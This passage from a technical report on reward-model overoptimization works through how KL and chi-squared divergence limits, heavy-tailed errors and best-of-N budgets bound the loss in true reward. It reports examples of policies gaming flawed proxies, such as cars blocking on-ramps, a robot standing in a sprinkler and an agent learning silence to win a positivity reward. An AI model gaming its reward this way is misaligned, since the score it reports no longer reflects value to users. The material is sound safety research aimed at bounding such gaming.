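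The divergence measure also changes how much training favors high-scoring outputs. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by an exponential of its score. Under a chi-squared limit, Zhang and colleagues' Lemma 5.1 gives the same cutoff rule that Bakshi and Bose derived. An output 10 points above the cutoff then gets ten times the boost of an output 1 point above it. With a KL penalty coefficient of 1, it would get about 8,100 times the boost.

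### When the error is heavy-tailed

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how badly a KL limit can fail when errors are not sub-Gaussian. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$. Its Theorem 1 states that for any heavy-tailed distribution, any target $M$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, there is another distribution with a mean above $M$ and a KL divergence from the original below $\epsilon$.

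The proof raises the probability of an error above a threshold $t$ to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the mean error, because the extra outputs all have errors above $t$. The KL divergence from the reference policy is roughly $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{P(\text{error} > t)}$. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ rises.

Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ and has nothing to do with true reward. With $c = 10$, the numbers are:

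| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it, reference policy | Chance of exceeding it, new policy | Rise in average score | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 15 | 0.02 | 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

True reward is the same in every row. From each row to the next, the policy hacks less often but more severely, and KL barely changes while chi-squared changes a lot. This error has a standard deviation of 0.87, so a chi-squared limit of 1 would keep the rise in average error to at most 0.87.

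If true reward lies between 0 and 1, catastrophic Goodhart (Kwa and colleagues' name for this failure) cannot lower its expected value by more than $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, whatever the reward model does. At a KL of 0.0003, the loss is at most 0.012, but a safety case still cannot use a higher score as evidence of a better policy. The danger to users comes at larger KL budgets. At 2 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), the bound is 1, the whole scale, and only knowledge of the reward model's errors can tighten it.

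Light tails give a stronger guarantee when the error is also independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 4 covers the case where score is true reward plus an independent error, both are light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit. Expected true reward then grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks to zero. If true reward and error are normally distributed with equal variance, half of every gain in score is a gain in true reward, however far training goes.

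Independence is the weak point. In the three-output example the error is bounded, which is as light as a tail can be, yet hard optimization drives true reward toward zero because the only overrated output is also the worst one. Kwa and colleagues also give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true reward. True reward follows a standard bell curve, and the error is large only when true reward lies between −1 and 1. Selecting for extreme scores then finds mostly mediocre outputs with large errors. (The paper gives the limiting true reward as 0. It is actually 1, because the highest scores come from the top of the mediocre range, but true reward still stops growing.)

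A bounded-regret premise does not require the reward model's errors to be independent of true reward. The bound $s\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ holds however the two are related, so the developer needs evidence only about the tail of the error distribution. Independence would support the much stronger claim that more optimization keeps helping, but no safety case should rely on that claim.

### What tail tests have found

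Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models that were small even by 2024 standards, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly like a bell curve, as did the Pythia model's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens. The shape of the distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous.

Because sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for token strings with very high scores. The best string scored only about 1.9 points above the average and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model. A policy that used it 1% of the time would raise its average score by about 0.02 points and its KL divergence by about 13 nats. A KL limit is at risk of failing only if scores grow faster than the improbability of the outputs, measured in nats, and this string's score was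 far too low for that. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

More recent measurements mostly agree about the tails but are less reassuring about independence. Zhang and colleagues write that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) examined six reward models, including four from the Skywork V2 series, and found that correct answers had higher average scores but incorrect answers often had more variable ones. This greater variability can make the highest-scoring answers mostly incorrect, even without a heavy tail. Suppose half of all answers are correct, with normally distributed scores of mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while the incorrect half have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. Then 63% of answers scoring above 2 are correct,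 but only 7% of those scoring above 5 are.

Optimization can also find a tail that ordinary sampling misses. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to attack a Skywork reward model with raw token codes, which need not form readable text. Under a KL penalty, the reward distribution developed a pronounced upper tail, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, the second score leveled off instead. They saw the same pattern when they made a light-tailed reward heavy-tailed by raising its scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. Because the "true" reward was another learned model, these experiments would not reveal an error that both models share.

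Nearly all of these tests measure the tail of the *score*, but the premise concerns the tail of the *error*, which requires labels to measure. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) describes a standard method, which fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the values above a high threshold. The distribution's shape parameter $\xi$ is positive for power-law tails, zero for roughly exponential ones and negative for bounded ones. The paper points out that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted this distribution nor checked whether their estimates stayed stable as the threshold changed.

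The standard error of the estimate is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of values above the threshold. To distinguish a $\xi$ of 0.1 from zero with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 465 of these values. If the threshold marks the top 1% of errors, that means labelling about 46,500 outputs. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes the same trade-off for the Hill estimator, another common method, which it applies to the scores of each prompt's candidate answers. Using only the few highest values makes the estimate noisy, but using more brings in the body of the distribution, where the formula no longer applies.

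Even a perfect estimate of $\xi = 0$ would not justify a KL limit, because the lognormal distribution has $\xi = 0 $ but is heavy-tailed by Kwa and colleagues' definition. The lognormal has finite variance, so a chi-squared limit would still work.

The developer can therefore best support the tail condition through design. If true reward is a share of correct answers, between 0 and 1, and the developer clips the score to the same range, every error lies between −1 and 1, so no tail test is necessary. Clipping has a drawback when the true reward has no natural limits. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to care about very large losses if its reward were clipped. Even a bounded error can be large and rare, so the developer still has to estimate $\sigma$ with enough labels to catch something like C.

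Where clipping is unsuitable, a developer can audit the highest-scoring outputs. *Whether or Where?* (2026) tests such a rule for best-of-N on 65 combinations of task and reward model. It checks the top-ranked answers on one part of the data, limits the number of draws if the results are poor, and evaluates the limit on another part.

### A bound from correlation

Sometimes a developer has a correlation between score and true reward instead of an error spread. Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy by this correlation, and their Theorem 5.1 turns it into a guarantee:

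$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma_{r^*}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\hat\Delta}{\sigma_{\hat r}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The left side is the gain in expected true reward over the reference policy, $\Delta$, in units of the true reward's standard deviation. The first term in the brackets is the gain in score, in units of the score's standard deviation. The square root is the penalty, which combines the chi-squared divergence with $1-\rho^2$, the fraction of the true reward's variance that the score does not explain. The correlation $\rho$ and both standard deviations are for the reference policy's outputs, and the optimized policy must produce only outputs that the reference policy can also produce.

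In the three-output example, $\rho$ is 0.79. Moving 10 percentage points from A to B raises the score by 0.20 standard deviations, and the penalty is 0.125. Subtracting the penalty leaves about 0.074, and dividing by $\rho$ gives 0.093. Multiplying by the true reward's standard deviation of 0.158 gives a guaranteed gain of 0.015, about half the actual gain of 0.03.

A worse proxy (a smaller $\rho$) always gives a weaker guarantee, because the increase in the penalty outweighs the increase in the factor $1/\rho$. If $\rho$ were 0.5 in the example and everything else stayed the same, the guaranteed gain would fall to 0.007.

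The developer has to estimate $\rho$ from labels because it depends on the true reward. The guarantee improves as $\rho$ rises, so a developer can safely use the lower end of a confidence interval. If score and true reward were normally distributed, a hundred labels would put a correlation of 0.79 between about 0.70 and 0.86, and using 0.70 would lower the guaranteed gain only from 0.015 to 0.012. But they aren't normally distributed. If the sample happens to contain no C, the measured correlation is exactly 1 and the penalty disappears, just as the measured error spread would be zero. The formula for the confidence interval doesn't account for this possibility, so a safety case needs a bound on rare errors as well as an estimate of $\rho$.

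Published experiments haven't solved this problem. In their work on robust optimization, Liu and colleagues write that no principled method exists for choosing the correlation. For each task, they tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic control and 0.9 for glucose monitoring. Those values are good settings for an algorithm, but they aren't evidence of how well the score correlates with the true reward.

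### Tasks with many steps

For a chatbot that gives one answer, $\chi^2$ compares the probabilities of complete answers. For an agent that acts over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compare occupancy measures. An occupancy measure is a policy's discounted visit counts, rescaled to add up to 1:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big]$$

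Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The rescaled counts behave like probabilities, so the whole argument for single answers still holds when $\mu_\pi$ replaces the answer probabilities.

As the insulin experiment showed, limiting the divergence in action probabilities at each step doesn't have the same effect. Suppose an agent can make an irreversible mistake at any step. The reference policy makes it with probability 0.1% per step and the optimized policy with probability 1%, so the KL divergence at each step is only 0.014. After 100 steps, the reference policy has made the mistake in 9.5% of runs and the optimized policy in 63%. From then on, the two policies spend their time in different situations, and the reward model's accuracy in the reference policy's situations is weak evidence of its accuracy in the optimized policy's situations.

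A limit on the divergence between complete runs would also be sound, because that divergence is never smaller than the divergence between occupancy measures. But the divergence between runs tends to grow with task length, so the limit would have to be loose for long tasks. Occupancy measures are harder to compute. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the density ratio by training a second network, a discriminator, to tell the two policies' behavior apart. Their algorithm alternates between updating the discriminator and the policy.

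They tried it in five environments, each with a plausible but flawed proxy:

- In traffic control, the proxy rewards average speed, and the controlled cars learn to block on-ramps so that highway traffic moves freely.
- In pandemic response, the proxy omits the political cost of lockdowns.
- In glucose monitoring, it puts too much weight on the cost of insulin.
- In a small grid world, a robot that should water tomatoes can stand in a sprinkler, from where every plant looks watered.
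- In the language-model environment, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the truth.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | No limit | KL per action | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,250 | −1,150 | −930 |
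| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −48,900 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

In the last row, action and occupancy limits are the same. In glucose monitoring, a penalty on actions left the policy slightly worse than the reference policy, while a penalty on occupancy recovered 86% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward. Chi-squared usually beat KL, but KL did slightly better in pandemic response (−10.24 against −10.68) when Laidlaw and colleagues compared only the situations visited, not the actions.

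These figures probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. Each entry uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a developer who can't measure true reward couldn't choose it this way. The experiments support the theory's main prediction that closeness in occupancy prevents large losses, but they don't show that such a developer could find the right penalty strength another way.

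Liu and colleagues' extension trains the policy directly against the worst true reward that fits the assumed correlation. Policies trained this way had better worst-case returns than those from Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, and their true rewards were competitive.

Liu and colleagues found that the discriminator in the original algorithm received too few updates, so it underestimated density ratios, and the policy still reached situations that the reference policy never visited. Training the discriminator longer greatly reduced such visits. In pandemic response and glucose monitoring the discriminator detected none, but they suspect that it may have missed rare ones. Their error bound for the estimated ratio shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. An estimate of $\chi^2$ from a discriminator is therefore weaker evidence than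 one computed from a language model's own probabilities.

### What the reference policy has to be

A policy kept close to a weak reference policy will also be weak. In pandemic response, training under the chi-squared limit recovered only 11% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward. With a chi-squared limit of $c$, true reward cannot rise by more than $\sigma_{r^*}\sqrt{c}$. For example, suppose a reference policy gives A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time, and B is better by 0.3. A limit of 1 allows a gain of at most 0.03, and always giving B would take a chi-squared divergence of 99.

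A developer can respond by improving the reward model instead of loosening the limit. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* takes this approach in four of the five environments above. Its method repeatedly trains a policy on the proxy, collects preferences between that policy's behavior and the reference policy's, and learns a correction that mainly lowers rewards the proxy set too high. The resulting policies beat the reference policy in every environment and did at least as well as policies trained under a divergence limit. Even when the reference policy was random, the method did at least as well as the alternatives tested. However, the preferences were simulated from the true reward. In glucose monitoring, very long training against the repaired reward also eventually made the policy worse, so a repaired proxy still needs a divergence limit.

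The developer can also optimize in stages. At each stage, the developer optimizes within the limit, checks the new policy, makes it the next reference policy and measures the error spread again on its outputs. The regrets add up, so five stages that each allow a loss of 0.02 allow 0.10 in total, unless the developer measures true reward again between stages.

An unsafe reference policy is a more serious problem, because no choice of divergence removes its faults. The developer still needs the absolute floor and a measured rate of harmful outputs. A very cautious reference policy, such as one that refuses most requests, is easy to show safe, but it gives useful answers such a low probability that the divergence limit rules out most of the benefit. A suitable reference policy gives good answers fairly often and almost never gives harmful ones.

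### Reference policies that imitate people

Cohen and colleagues show that learning to imitate people who behave well doesn't guarantee that a reference model is safe, although developers sometimes argue that it does. Imitation training keeps the KL divergence *from the people to the model* small. If doctors never prescribe a certain lethal dose and the model does so one time in a thousand, that divergence is only 0.001. An optimized policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the doctors, because it sometimes prescribes a dose that they never prescribe.

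They also prove that an optimizer can exploit this gap with little divergence from the reference policy. Their Theorem 1 considers an ideal imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about how people act, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. For every such hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, then predicts actions that maximize the agent's reward. If the second hypothesis's program is $k$ bits longer, the imitator initially gives it at least $2^{-k}$ times the weight of the first. That ratio stays the same until the event, because both hypotheses fit the earlier data equally well. A policy can then switch to maximizing reward and add only about $k$ bits of divergence in total, however long the task goes on. More training data helps extremely slowly, since simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

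Real language models are not ideal imitators, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment in which Mixtral played a student and an agent played the teacher. The agent was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. The reference policy was Mixtral, and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, and continued silence added almost none. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's conversations better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time, and better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

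A budget of 10 nats is enough for a policy to always do something that the reference policy does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. A chi-squared limit of 1 would have kept such behavior below 0.7% of conversations. They also found that lengthening conversations under the same total budget did not make the behavior less frequent, and with 20 nats it became more frequent. A safety case should therefore state the divergence for a whole conversation or task, because a per-token average can look reassuringly small.

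Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any still-plausible hypothesis about how people act. It asks a person for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, a policy that stays close to this imitator is also guaranteed to stay close to the people it imitates. Nobody knows how to build such an imitator at scale, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

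The central inequality still holds under this objection, because it depends on the error spread on the reference model's outputs and the divergence from that model, not on the people the model imitated. But the objection does mean that good demonstrations aren't evidence enough that the reference model is safe. The developer has to test the model that training actually uses, with the same sampling settings.

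A developer using ordinary sampling would need to check tens of thousands of conversations to find a behavior that occurs once in 22,000. The developer can search more efficiently with an optimizer, by rewarding a policy for the harmful behavior itself, giving it the same divergence budget as the real training run, and measuring how much of the behavior it produces. If it produces a lot, the budget is too large or the reference policy is unsuitable. A failed search is weaker evidence, because the optimizer may have been poor. Cohen and colleagues, for example, discarded one of their four 10-nat agents because its reward never came close to that of the others.

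## Conditioning on the optimization budget

The optimization budget is all the search effort that anyone applies against a reward model, during or after training. Divergence measures how far the resulting policy has moved. The central inequality holds for every policy within the divergence limit, so a developer who knew the final system's divergence exactly would need no separate limit on effort. But chi-squared divergence is hard to estimate after reinforcement learning, and a measurement at release can't include what users do later. A developer can count and cap effort in advance, so a budget condition is useful wherever limited effort guarantees limited divergence.

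KL divergence can be a poor measure of optimization effort. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that a policy can drift in directions that affect neither the score nor the true reward, which increases KL divergence without any optimization. A very small but well-aimed change can also alter behavior a lot within a small KL budget.

### What counts as search

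| Kind of search | What to record | What it implies about divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N | An exact ceiling |
| Reinforcement learning | Steps and penalty coefficient | A trend from steps, and a ceiling from the penalty if the optimizer works |
| Revising prompts | Every version scored | No useful ceiling |
| Choosing among checkpoints, runs and settings | Every candidate, including discarded ones | Nothing beyond the chosen policy's own divergence |
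| Resampling by users | Replies per request | Multiplies N |

When Gao and colleagues trained without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They observed this trend for one algorithm with one set of settings, and a different learning rate would change it.

The penalty coefficient $\tau$ gives something closer to an upper bound on KL divergence. If training leaves the policy no worse than the reference policy on the penalized objective, its score gain is at least $\tau$ times its KL divergence. With $\tau = 0.1$ and a score gain of 0.2, KL is at most 2 nats. The weak point is the condition on the penalized objective, since checking it requires an estimate of the KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping early, although they warn that this may depend on their settings.

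Prompt revision is easy to leave out of the optimization budget because it changes no weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a production system in which one revised prompt raised the share of the system's explanations that passed a judge's check from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at identifying defects did not improve.

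Choosing among checkpoints can bias the evidence, even though the central inequality covers the chosen policy however the developer chose it. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and the developer estimates the true reward of each with a standard error of 0.016. The best-looking one will seem about 0.03 better than it is. The developer therefore needs new labels for the chosen checkpoint, and a reviewer needs to know that there were 20 candidates.

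### From draws to divergence

Best-of-N is the one common method in which effort fixes divergence exactly. Suppose no two outputs tie, and let $u$ be the share of the reference policy's outputs that score below a given output. Best-of-N returns that output if one of the N draws produces it and the other N − 1 all score lower. The density ratio is therefore $N u^{N-1}$, as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves, and it never exceeds N. Averaging over $u$ gives

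$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}, \qquad \chi^2 = \frac{(N-1)^2}{2N-1}$$

KL grows with the logarithm of the number of draws, N, while chi-squared grows roughly as N/2. Going from 16 draws to 256 raises KL from 1.8 to 4.5 and chi-squared from 7 to 127.

With ties, the formulas become upper bounds, which Mroueh (2024) proves under mild assumptions in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. Best-of-3 in the three-output example has a chi-squared divergence of 0.62, while the formula gives 0.80. The gap can be much larger on prompts with an obvious answer. If the reference policy gives the top-scoring answer 90% of the time, KL stays below 0.11 however large N is. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes a closer estimate for such cases, based on the probability of the output that best-of-N selects.

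The formulas also give upper limits for every other way of picking one of N draws. A selector can return an output from a given set only if at least one draw landed in that set, and best-of-N reaches this limit for every set of top-scoring outputs. The limits therefore still apply when users resample. If a user picks one of four replies from a best-of-4 system, the divergence is at most that of best-of-16, however they choose. If the developer also trained the model, the density ratios from training and selection multiply. For example, if training makes some outputs four times as likely, best-of-4 can then make them 16 times as likely as they were before training.

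### The tail assumption decides the verdict

This example keeps the running example's score spread of 0.15 and error spread of 0.10, but assumes the scores follow a bell curve, so there are no ties. The table applies the two penalties from earlier, $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$ when the developer knows only the error spread and $s\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ when the error is also sub-Gaussian with $s = 0.10$. The last column shows what would happen if the error were normal and independent of true reward. In that case, 56% of any score gain would be a gain in true reward, according to a formula from Gao and colleagues.

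| N | Score gain | Guaranteed true gain, error spread only | Guaranteed true gain, sub-Gaussian error | True gain, independent normal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.15 | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.09 |
| 16 | 0.26 | 0.00 | +0.07 | +0.15 |
| 256 | 0.42 | −0.70 | +0.12 | +0.24 |

The assumption about tails makes no difference at four draws, but at 256 it determines whether the developer can claim a solid improvement or none. A developer who knows only the spread of the errors gets the best guarantee at four or five draws, and can support a premise that allows a regret of 0.10 up to about 35 draws.

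A developer could easily misuse the sub-Gaussian column by measuring a standard deviation of 0.10, assuming a bell curve, and setting $s$ to 0.10. The errors in the three-output example also have a standard deviation of 0.10, but their sub-Gaussian parameter is 0.33, because the only error is large and rare. With $s = 0.33$, best-of-N has no guaranteed gain at any of the three values of N. With $s = 0.10$, the developer would certify a gain of 0.12 at 256 draws for a system whose true reward falls by 0.55.

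The −0.70 is somewhat too pessimistic for rewards between 0 and 1, because reaching it would require overrating the top outputs by more than 2. Limiting every error to at most 1 improves the guarantee only to about −0.50, but a much smaller limit would help. If no output were misscored by more than 0.10 in either direction, the penalty would be at most 0.20 and the guaranteed gain at 256 draws would be 0.23, making a budget condition almost unnecessary. But no sample of labels can establish such a limit for outputs that nobody has seen.

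### How regret grows with N

Huang and colleagues analyze best-of-N against any comparator with an average coverage coefficient of $C$. For rewards between 0 and 1, their Theorem 3.1 states that once N is large enough relative to $C$,

$$\text{Regret} \;\lesssim\; \frac{C\,\ln(1/e_{\text{rms}})}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,e_{\text{rms}}$$

where $e_{\text{rms}}$ is again the reward model's root-mean-square error. The first term is the cost of searching too little, since a few draws may contain nothing as good as the comparator's outputs. The second is the cost of searching too much, since more draws reach further into the rare outputs that the reward model may have wrong. With $C = 2$ and an error of 0.10, the two terms balance at about 13 draws.

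The theorem doesn't specify the constant hidden by $\lesssim$, so a developer can't get a value of $\varepsilon$ for a safety case from the theorem. The constant is known when regret is measured against the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence of best-of-N is always below N/2, so this regret is at most $\sigma\sqrt{N/2}$ minus the score gain.

Theorem 3.2 shows that for any large enough N, some case consistent with the stated error has regret of order $\sqrt{N}\,e_{\text{rms}}$, up to logarithmic factors, so regret can grow with N. For example, suppose nearly every output is worth 0.8 and scores 0.8, but one in 64 is worthless and scores slightly more than 0.8. The root-mean-square error is 0.10. Best-of-64 returns a worthless output 63% of the time, and expected true reward falls by 0.50. With 16 draws, the worst error of this kind at the same root-mean-square error is more common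 but smaller (one output in 16, overrated by 0.4), and the loss is 0.23. Quadrupling the draws about doubles the loss, until the error spans the whole reward scale.

The second part of the theorem is that tuning N doesn't fully solve the problem, because for every N there is a case in which regret is at least of order $e_{\text{rms}}^{2/3}$. Halving that bound requires cutting the reward model's error to about a third, whereas with a better selection method it is enough to cut the error in half.

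Huang and colleagues' better method is called InferenceTimePessimism. It draws N outputs and uses their scores to set a cutoff. It then goes through a set of outputs one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff, returning the first one accepted. A coefficient $\eta$ controls how cautious the method is. Theorem 4.1 bounds its regret, again up to a constant, by

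$$\sqrt{C}\,e_{\text{rms}} + \eta\, C + \frac{e_{\text{rms}}^2}{\eta}$$

for every N above a threshold of roughly $1/\eta$. N doesn't appear in the bound. More draws only bring the method closer to a fixed target policy, which follows the cutoff rule that Bakshi and Bose derived and makes no output more than about $1/\eta$ times as likely as the reference policy does. In the original three-output example with $\eta = 0.1$, the target policy earns 0.764, compared with 0.739 for best-of-N at its peak.

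A safety case that relies on best-of-N has to cap N, because an engineer who raises N to improve quality can void the premise. If the developer uses the pessimistic method instead, the premise fixes $\eta$, and the engineer can raise N without weakening the guarantee. True reward can still fall as N grows if it started out above the guaranteed level.

The experiments mostly support this. Huang and colleagues tested both methods with four reward models and up to 8,192 draws from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), parts of a multiple-choice exam (MMLU) and harder mathematics (MATH). Each cell shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference policy, with best-of-N first and the pessimistic method second.

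| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B parameters | −5.6 / +0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | +3.3 / +3.4 |
| GEMMA-RM, 2B | +4.1 / +5.6 | +7.6 / +14.3 | +15.4 / +18.4 |
| LLAMA-RM, 3B | +12.1 / +12.0 | +25.4 / +24.5 | +41.7 / +41.5 |
| ARMO-RM, 7B | +13.1 / +12.4 | +16.2 / +21.1 | +21.7 / +26.7 |

With the weakest reward model, heavy search made the system worse than no search on two of the three tasks, and pessimism removed most or all of the damage. With better reward models, many of the differences are within the noise. Huang and colleagues also used the best $\eta$ for each case, which a developer couldn't do without an answer key.

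Other methods cap divergence in similar ways. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of best-of-N that picks among the N outputs at random, with probabilities proportional to an exponential of the score. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the exponential's coefficient is 2, no output becomes more than $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely, so KL stays below 2 nats for every N. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) limits divergence in much the same way by adding random noise to the scores, which also protects the privacy of the people who supplied the preference data.

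### Overoptimization curves

The theorems describe worst cases. To see what typically happens, Gao and colleagues had a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgment. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy and recorded the gold score. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gain in gold score followed

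$$d\,(a - b\,d) \;\text{ for best-of-N}, \qquad d\,(a - b\ln d) \;\text{ for reinforcement learning}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. Larger proxies had flatter declines. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data on up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The best-of-N formula gives a rough safety margin. The gold score falls back to the reference policy's level at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks. If the peak is at 11 draws (1.5 nats), the gain should disappear at around 1,100 draws (6 nats). For reinforcement learning the multiple is $e^2$, or about 7.4. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-N for the same gain, so a developer can't apply a safe KL found for best-of-N to a training run.

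*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. It used a win rate judged by GPT-4 as the true reward.

The 2022 curves left open how the budget should depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 answers for each of 128 test prompts. The highest gold score that best-of-N could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fit almost equally well.

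They also prove, in a simplified model, that the gain is at most

$$\sigma_{r^*}\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The useful budget therefore grows with the logarithm of $M$. Ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-N means about ten times as many draws. Since nobody knows $p$ for a real system, the result tells a developer how to scale a budget that has already worked but doesn't supply the first one. It is also a limit on gains. Past that point more divergence can't help, but the theorem doesn't say how much it hurts.

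Training runs on quite different tasks show the same rise and fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained on rewards from grading checklists and tested on a different distribution of questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) logs practical training failures, and *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model.

| Run | Proxy reward | True measure |
|---|---|---|
| *Rubric Dropout*, medicine | Rises to 72% | Peaks at 31.2% near step 240, then averages 28.2% over steps 400–600 |
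| *Rubric Dropout*, science | Average of 87.6% over steps 400–600 | Peaks at 67.5%, then averages 50.4% over steps 400–600 |
| *What Broke & Why* | Rises to about 0.50 | Falls from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000 |
| *Better Call Reward* | Rises from −0.35 to −0.09 | Falls from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 |

A step limit that was safe in one of these runs would have been far too high in another. In the legal run, accuracy was already falling within the first tenth of training.

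The legal run also logged a KL divergence of only 0.007 at step 45, which is probably an average per token. If the figure covered complete answers, the divergence bounds would limit the change in accuracy between steps 15 and 45 to about 0.08, but accuracy fell by 0.17. Noise could explain some of the drop, since the test had only 84 questions. At 200 tokens per answer, 0.007 per token would be about 1.5 nats per answer, which is enough to allow the full drop. A safety case that used the logged figure as the divergence for a complete answer would then understate it by a factor of 200.

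Developers can partly restore the optimization budget by retraining the reward model on new comparisons. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that splitting a run into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds $b\,d\ln k$ to the final reward, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining slows overoptimization but the gains shrink with each round.

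### Why a high win rate does not show low regret

Developers often report optimization results as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the optimized policy's output to the reference policy's, with ties counting half. Regret depends on how much better or worse the outputs are, which a win rate doesn't measure.

In the three-output example, best-of-40 gives B 67% of the time and C 33% of the time. By true reward, it wins 54% of comparisons with the reference policy, but its expected true reward is 0.535, down from 0.612. Most of its wins are small, because B is only slightly better than A, but some of its losses are large. Making C a hundred times as harmful would not change the win rate.

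The numbers are worse when the reward model is also the judge. Best-of-40 then wins 86% of comparisons in the example. Jain and colleagues note that, without ties, best-of-N wins N/(N+1) of comparisons when judged by the same scores it uses to select. At 256 draws that is 99.6%, while its regret may be growing with $\sqrt{N}$.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend the win rate as the better target. Preference data contains only comparisons, so they doubt that a numerical true reward is meaningful in many settings. They show that if the reward model seldom misorders pairs of the reference policy's outputs, best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves the best possible win rate, and that Huang and colleagues' method can do much worse by this measure. This helps explain why best-of-N works so well in practice. But they also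 prove that regret in true reward can be large even when the reward model misorders few pairs. In the three-output example, it misorders only about one pair in fifty, however bad C is.

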